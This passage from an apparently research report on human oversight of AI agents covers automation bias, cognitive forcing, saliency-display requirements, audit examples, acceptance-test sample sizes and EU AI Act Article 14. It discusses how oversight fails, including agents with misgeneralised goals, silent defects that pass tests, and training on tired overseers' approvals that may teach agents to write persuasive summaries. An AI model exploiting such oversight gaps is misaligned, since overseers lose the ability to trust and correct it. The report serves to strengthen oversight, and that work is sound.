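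At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a cash bonus. In the group with contrasting scenes, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who chose to play (p = 0.006), which is good evidence that this group's trust was calibrated to the agent's quality. No other group showed this pattern. The group with contrasting scenes was no more satisfied with the demonstrations than the other groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the benefit.

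The software chose scenes by calculating both versions' scores with the true reward and picking the scene where the scores differed most. Anyone who can calculate those scores could tell the overseer which version is better. For an agent whose true performance is unknown, the software would have to use another rule, such as how differently the two versions behave, and the experiment does not show whether that would work as well. The experiment also used artificial updates, in which the software switched between six agents that the researchers had trained in advance.

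### Committing to a judgment first

Another approach is to make people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Otherwise they tend to start from the AI's answer and adjust it too little, an effect called anchoring. This commit-first method is one of several cognitive forcing methods, which discourage people from quickly accepting the AI's answer by making them wait, consider an alternative or give a reason.

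According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may most need the help.

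In five studies with 731 people, described in the same summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A signed map of one game frame might meet that condition when an overseer is checking whether the agent mistook a patch of background for a coin. It is unlikely to do so when the overseer is judging the agent's goal, which would still require working out what the agent would do in other levels.

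*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the forcing methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. One remedy is to use them only when the risk of overreliance is highest. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice before they could decide. This reduced overreliance and made their final decisions more accurate. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. The pause came after the advice, so this result supports slowing people down, but not commit-first in particular.

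Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the human may matter less when the AI is strong. *AI Consilium* reports a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

A warning about automation bias may also help. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulation study in which people did better after researchers told them about the bias and urged them to verify the system. Adding a second crew member made no difference.

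Most of these experiments measured whether people followed wrong advice, not whether their confidence matched their accuracy. They also involved one decision at a time. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, and an overseer who had to commit to a view on each one would save little time by using the agent. A more practical version might be to write down one specific test before looking at the agent's work. In the task with the refunds, a person who had decided in advance to test a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect. Nobody has tested this version with the silent defects, and it depends on the overseer knowing enough to choose a good test.

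### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight gets worse the longer people do it. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled and leaves them with the rare emergencies that demand the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse. An agent produces more text than anyone can read and asks for permission so often that people stop considering each request. The overseer also gets less practice at the task itself.

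They add that developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training on those approvals could teach agents to write more such summaries, which would weaken oversight further.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. There is good evidence, including from the studies of Magentic-UI, that overseers struggle with the amount of material. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the oversight of coding agents as a set of improvised habits. Mitchell and colleagues cite it for two shortcuts among these habits, treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The silent defects are cases where the second shortcut fails.

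There is less evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on early research that measured brain activity during essay writing. In the silent-defect experiment, frequent users of AI agents were no worse at fixing defects than people who seldom used them. The experiment had 36 participants, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect. A proper test would have to follow the same overseers for months. The paper describes the feedback loop in training as a possibility but does not measure it directly.

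One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The silent-defect experiment partly supports the objection, because people found many more defects after seeing a single set of results, although their confidence did not adapt.

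Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that using an explanation takes attention and judgment, which prolonged oversight wears down. The new interface for Magentic-UI supports their point, since it saved time but did not help people catch more errors.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents will need no oversight. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human preferences works only if people's approval is a reliable sign of good behaviour. This reply is strong for present systems but less decisive for future ones, because developers can also train agents on outcomes that do not depend on a tired person's approval.

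Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies beyond the interface, including commit-first methods, regular practice without AI, breaks, and overseers who gain nothing from approving the work. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This would measure accuracy on the job, and also calibration if overseers rated their confidence. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

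Experienced users seem to want something between constant approval and none. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, while two preferred it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. Fewer interruptions would reduce fatigue, but someone or something still has to decide which moments need attention. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review, and an agent that has not detected its own bug has no reason to ask about it.

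## Design requirements for oversight interfaces that use signed saliency

A good display can prevent some misreadings and make a test quick to run, but the overseer still has to decide what to test. The table lists ten requirements, each with a pass-or-fail check for the interface. Support for a requirement is "direct" if an experiment compared people's judgments with and without the feature, or with a close equivalent. It is "by analogy" if the experiment used a different task or kind of display. It is "argued" if the case rests on calculation or reasoning and nobody has tested the feature with people.

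| Requirement | The interface passes if | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Name the explained output and the baseline | A new user can find both on the screen, with their values | By analogy |
| Put both panels on one scale, and print their totals and net sum | +0.05 and −0.05 look equally strong, and the net sum equals the output minus the baseline output | Argued |
| Fix zero at the neutral colour, and mark the sign with something besides colour | A map of zeros looks blank, and a user can tell the signs apart in a greyscale screenshot | By analogy |
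| Flag signs that flip when the baseline or method changes | A test model with a known flip triggers the flag | Argued |
| Let the overseer remove an object and rerun the agent | An unchanged rerun reproduces the original, and removing an object that a test agent ignores changes nothing | By analogy |
| Show future behaviour when the question is about goals | The overseer sees recordings of situations in which the likely goals lead to different behaviour | Direct |
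| Record a judgment and confidence before the map appears | Every answer in the log has an earlier time stamp than the map | By analogy |
| Allow "cannot tell" | The option is always there and never approves an action | Argued |
| Seed known faults and give feedback | Every overseer's log contains planted faults of each important kind, and the overseer saw the result | By analogy |
| Withdraw the display from any task where it does not raise accuracy | Each task with a map has a test result that shows higher accuracy with it than without it | Direct |

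Neither "direct" entry comes from a test of a split display, because the experiments behind them used maps without signs or with unclear shading.

### Labels, scales and signs

The interface should label each map with the output it explains. An overseer who does not know which output that is cannot interpret the map's signs, since the same enemy can lower the value estimate and raise the probability of a jump. The nearest experimental evidence is about house prices, where people who saw unlabelled evidence followed the model almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The label should also give the baseline's value, or the overseer may think the map explains the whole estimate.

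Positive and negative attributions should share one colour scale, because with separate scales an enemy at −0.01 looks as strong as a coin at +0.15. The printed totals show whether large contributions cancel, which colour cannot. Any attribution that the map leaves out needs its own line, as in the CoinRun interface, or the numbers will not add up. For a value between 0 and 1, an absolute tolerance of 0.005 in the sum would be reasonable. A percentage tolerance would work badly, because even a tiny error is a large share of a net sum close to zero.

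The interface must give zero a fixed colour, because a colour scale stretched from the lowest score to the highest can show a wall with a positive score in the negative hue. A split display passes the greyscale check without extra marks because position shows the sign. A single diverging map needs plus and minus symbols or two kinds of outline to pass. Experiments with ordinary charts support the general concern about misleading colours, but nobody seems to have tested such symbols on a saliency map.

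### Testing a sign before relying on it

The earlier function f(x) = 2x is a simple test of the flag. Its attribution at x = 0.3 is positive with a baseline of 0 and negative with a baseline of 0.5, so an interface that compares these baselines must flag x. Designers have to choose the baselines in advance, because the attribution for every input to this function changes sign at some baseline, and a search through all baselines would flag everything. Two or three baselines that match real questions, such as an empty stretch of the level and an average frame, would be more useful.

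A flag means that the sign depends on the comparison, though the sign may still be correct. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the sign is correct, because attribution methods applied to GPT-2 agreed with one another far more than they agreed with interventions.

Removing an object and rerunning the agent is a more informative test than viewing a saliency map. Researchers who moved the coin or hid the opponent's paddle answered questions that saliency maps had left open. Non-experts have also learned more about agents from altered scenes, but only from scenes that researchers had prepared. The software should fill the gap with ordinary background instead of black. If the agent's moves involve randomness, the software should compare many runs with and without the object. If the agent sends messages or spends money, the rerun must take place in a sealed copy of its environment.

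For questions about goals, recordings of behaviour have the strongest support in the table, because people identified a Pac-Man agent's goal more than twice as often with such videos as with a saliency map. But the choice of recordings matters, because videos of ordinary CoinRun levels would show the agent collecting the coin every time it finished, whichever goal it had.

### Committing, abstaining and practising

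*To Trust or to Think* (2021) is one of the main experiments behind the advice to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. With 199 participants, it tested three designs that force people to think against two ordinary kinds of explanation and a condition with no AI. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* describes a failed attempt with psychiatric cases, which also suggests that this approach has limits.

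An interface should therefore not rely on this method alone. Recording the first judgment is useful even if it does not reduce overreliance, because the log then shows whether people change right answers to wrong ones after seeing the map, which no other part of the screen shows during real work.

The interface should offer a "cannot tell" option because a map sometimes doesn't contain the answer. Two agents with different goals may choose the same move for the same reasons, and a reviewer forced to answer would then be approving an agent on a guess. Offering the option does not ensure that people use it well. In the Breakout survey, more students picked the wrong agent after seeing the maps than chose "can't tell". Choosing the option also needs to have a consequence, such as holding the action until someone has run a test.

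Planted faults address a different problem, which is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in only 10 per cent of the ordinary trials, and students got no feedback on them. Adding 50 trials with feedback to a block of 250 ordinary ones made students better at finding the rare Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. It made little difference whether the extra trials came together in the middle or at random points.

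*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a similar method that airports use. Software projects images of weapons or bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, which makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance.

Planted faults have to resemble real ones. When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted trials. Practice with planted arithmetic errors may therefore do little to help an overseer notice that an agent has leaked private data. The benefit in the letter search also seemed to come from making targets feel more common rather than from the feedback itself.

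Feedback may matter more when people have to work out what to check. In the silent-defect experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants did extra checks about as often after seeing their first results (91.4 per cent of tasks) as before (91.7 per cent), but they recognised more of the silent defects (54.3 per cent, up from 30.6 per cent). There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. In real work, the software must also remove every planted fault before anyone uses the agent's output.

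The last requirement is to show saliency maps only for some questions, because in some experiments they did not help or did harm. Chess players solved fewer puzzles with two of three kinds of saliency map than with no map. An interface could reasonably show a map when the overseer asks what an agent reacts to and hide it when the overseer asks about the agent's goal.

### One audit screen

Suppose an auditor is reviewing the platform-game agent from the earlier examples. The value estimate is 0.90 for the current frame and 0.80 for the baseline, an empty stretch of the level. The attributions are +0.15 for the coin, −0.08 for the enemy and +0.03 for the wall. The table compares a typical split display with one that follows the requirements. The second display uses one scale for the whole episode, with full strength set at 0.20.

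| Part of the screen | Typical split display | Revised display |
|---|---|---|
| Panel titles | "Good news" and "Bad news" | "Raises the value estimate" and "Lowers the value estimate" |
| Values | Not shown | 0.90 here, 0.80 for an empty stretch |
| Coin | 100% of full strength | 75%, with a plus sign |
| Enemy | 100% of full strength | 40%, with a minus sign |
| Wall | 20% of full strength | 15%, with a plus sign and a flag |
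| Sums | Not shown | +0.18 and −0.08, net +0.10 |

The wall is flagged because of a second baseline, an average frame with a value of 0.95. Relative to that frame, the coin has an attribution of +0.08, the enemy −0.07 and the wall −0.06, totaling −0.05. The wall raises the estimate compared with an empty stretch but lowers it compared with an average frame, so the auditor should not describe it as simply good or bad for the agent.

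The auditor first wants to know what the estimate reacts to. Before the map appears, they write "mostly the coin" and say they are 80 per cent sure. The map seems to confirm this, giving the coin +0.15. They then paint out the coin, and the estimate falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. Painting out the wall instead lowers it to 0.87, and painting out both lowers it to 0.75. Either object alone is therefore nearly enough to keep the estimate high, and the coin's saliency value was a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. The auditor changes the answer to "the coin or the wall".

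Next, the auditor wants to know the agent's goal, and writes "to get the coin" with 70 per cent confidence. The screen shows no saliency map this time, because maps have not improved people's answers to this question. It shows recordings of 20 levels in which the coin is on a ledge away from the agent's usual route. The agent ignores the coin in 18 of them and runs to the end. The auditor changes the answer to "to reach the end of the level", with 90 per cent confidence.

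The screen then shows that the case was planted and that the agent's designers had trained it only on levels with the coin at the end. The auditor learns that the first answer was wrong and the final one was right. Without the recordings, "cannot tell" would have been the best answer, and the auditor could have asked for the test.

### Costs and conflicts

Meeting every requirement at once would crowd the screen. In the strategy-game experiment, people who had both saliency maps and reward bars ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined. The labels, totals and flags should therefore always be visible, while the second baseline's map and the full list of numbers can open on request. However, people who dislike effortful thinking may never open them.

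Weak attributions look faint on a fixed scale. An enemy with an attribution of −0.01 would appear at only 5 per cent of full strength in the revised display and could be invisible. A control that magnifies the attributions would solve this if it applied the same factor to both panels and displayed that factor, such as "×10".

Asking for a judgment before every map would take too long. At 20 seconds each, the judgments for a 300-step agent run would take 100 minutes. Asking before irreversible actions, at milestones and at a few random points makes more sense. Planted faults also take time. In the letter search, they added one trial for every five real ones, and students took about 8 per cent longer to decide that a real trial had no target. Some of that time may have gone into more careful searching, which planted faults are meant to encourage.

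Greater caution can also cause false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 20 are wrong. A new interface raises the share of wrong actions that the overseer catches from 50 to 70 per cent, but it also raises the share of correct actions that they stop from 5 to 10 per cent. The overseer then catches four more errors but stops 49 more correct actions. That would be worthwhile if each error could destroy a database, but not if it only left a typo.

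### What the acceptance test should measure

People's ratings cannot show whether an interface meets the final requirement. Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should test whether an explanation changes what people do, which they call its actionability. For people who debug agents, they describe five objective measures:

| Measure | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Easy to check | People may guess it, and it explains little about a long task |
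| Identifying the goal | Easy to score, and works in varied environments | Needs several agents with different rewards |
| Identifying the next sub-goal | Useful for long tasks | No agreed way to establish the true sub-goal |
| Saying what change to the scene would alter the action | Easy to check | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
| Time taken | Easy to record | Very noisy |

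For agents that work alongside people, they add the quality of the joint work and how often the partners get in each other's way.

Each measure also limits what the explanation may contain. If a display states the agent's next move, evaluators can't test it by asking people to predict that move. Asking what would happen if the scene changed suits signed saliency best, because people often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen without the object. In Gyevnar and Towers's example, an agent controls a soldier who protects a farmer from skeletons. Evaluators could ask people whether removing the nearest skeleton would change the soldier's move.

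They also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, to reveal whether people are guessing or favouring certain answers. In some cases, a plain statement of the agent's next action could replace this condition. The goal-identification experiment by Towers and colleagues included such a statement but no condition without an explanation, and people did slightly better with the statement than with the saliency map.

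### Design of the test

An acceptance test for a split display needs four groups: one that sees no map, one that sees an unsigned map, one that sees a single diverging map and one that sees the split display. The maps should all show the same attributions and differ only in how the software draws them. Every group should get the same game frames and practice. If overseers will have recordings and a tool for removing objects in their real work, the group without a map should have them in the test. Otherwise the test would overstate the map's benefit by including information that people could find elsewhere.

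The agents should cover four different goals, with several separately trained agents for each goal. The training reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, as CoinRun showed, so the researchers first have to confirm each goal with an intervention, such as moving the coin. They should also choose frames in which the four goals favour different moves.

In a second task, people should judge whether an agent has a fault. Half the agents should be sound, and half should have a planted fault, such as an edit that blinds them to buzzsaws or a dependence on hint pixels. Without the sound agents, someone could get a perfect score by calling every agent faulty.

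Towers and colleagues said that if they repeated their experiment, they would write clearer instructions, add attention checks, and consider using agents that make fewer mistakes and asking ten or twelve questions about each explanation instead of four. Recruiting the people who will do the job would also help. In the silent-defect experiment, beginner programmers fixed 16.7 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

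The test has three main outcomes: the share of goals that people identify correctly, the shares of faulty and sound agents that they call faulty, and the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. People should give their confidence as a percentage so that researchers can calculate this gap.

If "cannot tell" counts as a wrong answer, people who choose it for a fifth of the questions and guess the rest will average 20 per cent accuracy, instead of the 25 per cent they would get by guessing every question. Leaving those questions out would be worse, because a display could then appear to raise accuracy just by making people skip the hard ones. The test should therefore let people say "cannot tell" and then ask for their best guess, but an interface for real work should not ask for the guess.

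A display passes for a given task if people are significantly more accurate with it than without a map, and if false alarms and overconfidence do not rise by more than a limit the researchers set beforehand. An inconclusive result counts as a failure because every map takes time to read and some have made people less accurate.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose people identify 25 per cent of goals without a map, as they would by guessing, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 35 per cent. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of people in each is

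$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ is 0.25, p₂ is 0.35 and p̄ is their average, 0.30. The usual two-sided significance level of 5 per cent makes z_α 1.96. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size makes z_β 0.84. The result is

$$n = \frac{(1.270 + 0.542)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 328.5$$

which rounds up to 329 people per group if each person answers one question.

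If the full test compares the split display with each of the other three conditions, a Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by three. This raises z_α to 2.39 and the required sample size to 439 answers per group.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. If each person answers m questions and their answers have a correlation of ρ, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The published scores from Towers and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.12 for the videos and about zero for the saliency map, where most people were probably guessing. With 12 questions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so each group needs 922 answers, or 77 people.

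| Design | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| One question each, one comparison | 329 | 1,316 |
| One question each, three comparisons | 439 | 1,756 |
| Twelve questions each, three comparisons, correlation 0.1 | 77 | 308 |
| Twelve questions each, three comparisons, correlation 0.2 | 118 | 472 |

Under the same assumptions, a study with the same 77 people per group could also detect a rise in false alarms from 10 to 20 per cent if each person judged five sound agents.

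These sample sizes account for differences between people but not between agents. A study with only one agent per goal cannot show whether the display works for other agents, even with thousands of participants. Any one comparison also has a one in five chance of missing a real 10-point improvement, which could lead to withdrawing a display that helps. Detecting an improvement half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

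### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some interfaces to address automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. It covers high-risk AI systems, which people must be able to oversee effectively while the systems are in use. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, has to supply it in a way that enables overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

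- understand its abilities and limits and notice unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The text does not require saliency maps, set a minimum accuracy for overseers, or explicitly require providers to reduce automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely telling overseers that the bias exists. They argue for a stronger reading, in which providers should check whether their measures work because oversight has to be effective. An acceptance test like the one above would be one way to do this, though the Act does not prescribe it.

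Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few. The bias depends on the screen but also on workload, training and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. The Act requires that organisation to assign competent, trained and supported overseers, but this provision does not mention automation bias. They think it plausible that the organisation also has a duty to make overseers aware of the bias.

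Proving a violation would be difficult. One bad decision rarely shows that an overseer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time stamps of decisions. Planted faults would provide better evidence, because they produce repeated decisions with known answers. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that overseers may overcorrect and reject too many good outputs. This harms the organisation that uses the system and the people affected by its decisions, which is another reason to measure false alarms.

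As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set later dates for the rules on high-risk systems:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, in areas such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, or is one | 2 August 2028 |

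Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is for, so acting on its own does not by itself make it high-risk. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text. Research agents like those trained on CoinRun would normally fall under this exemption.

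Official technical standards could eventually define what awareness of automation bias means in practice, and a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that future standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.
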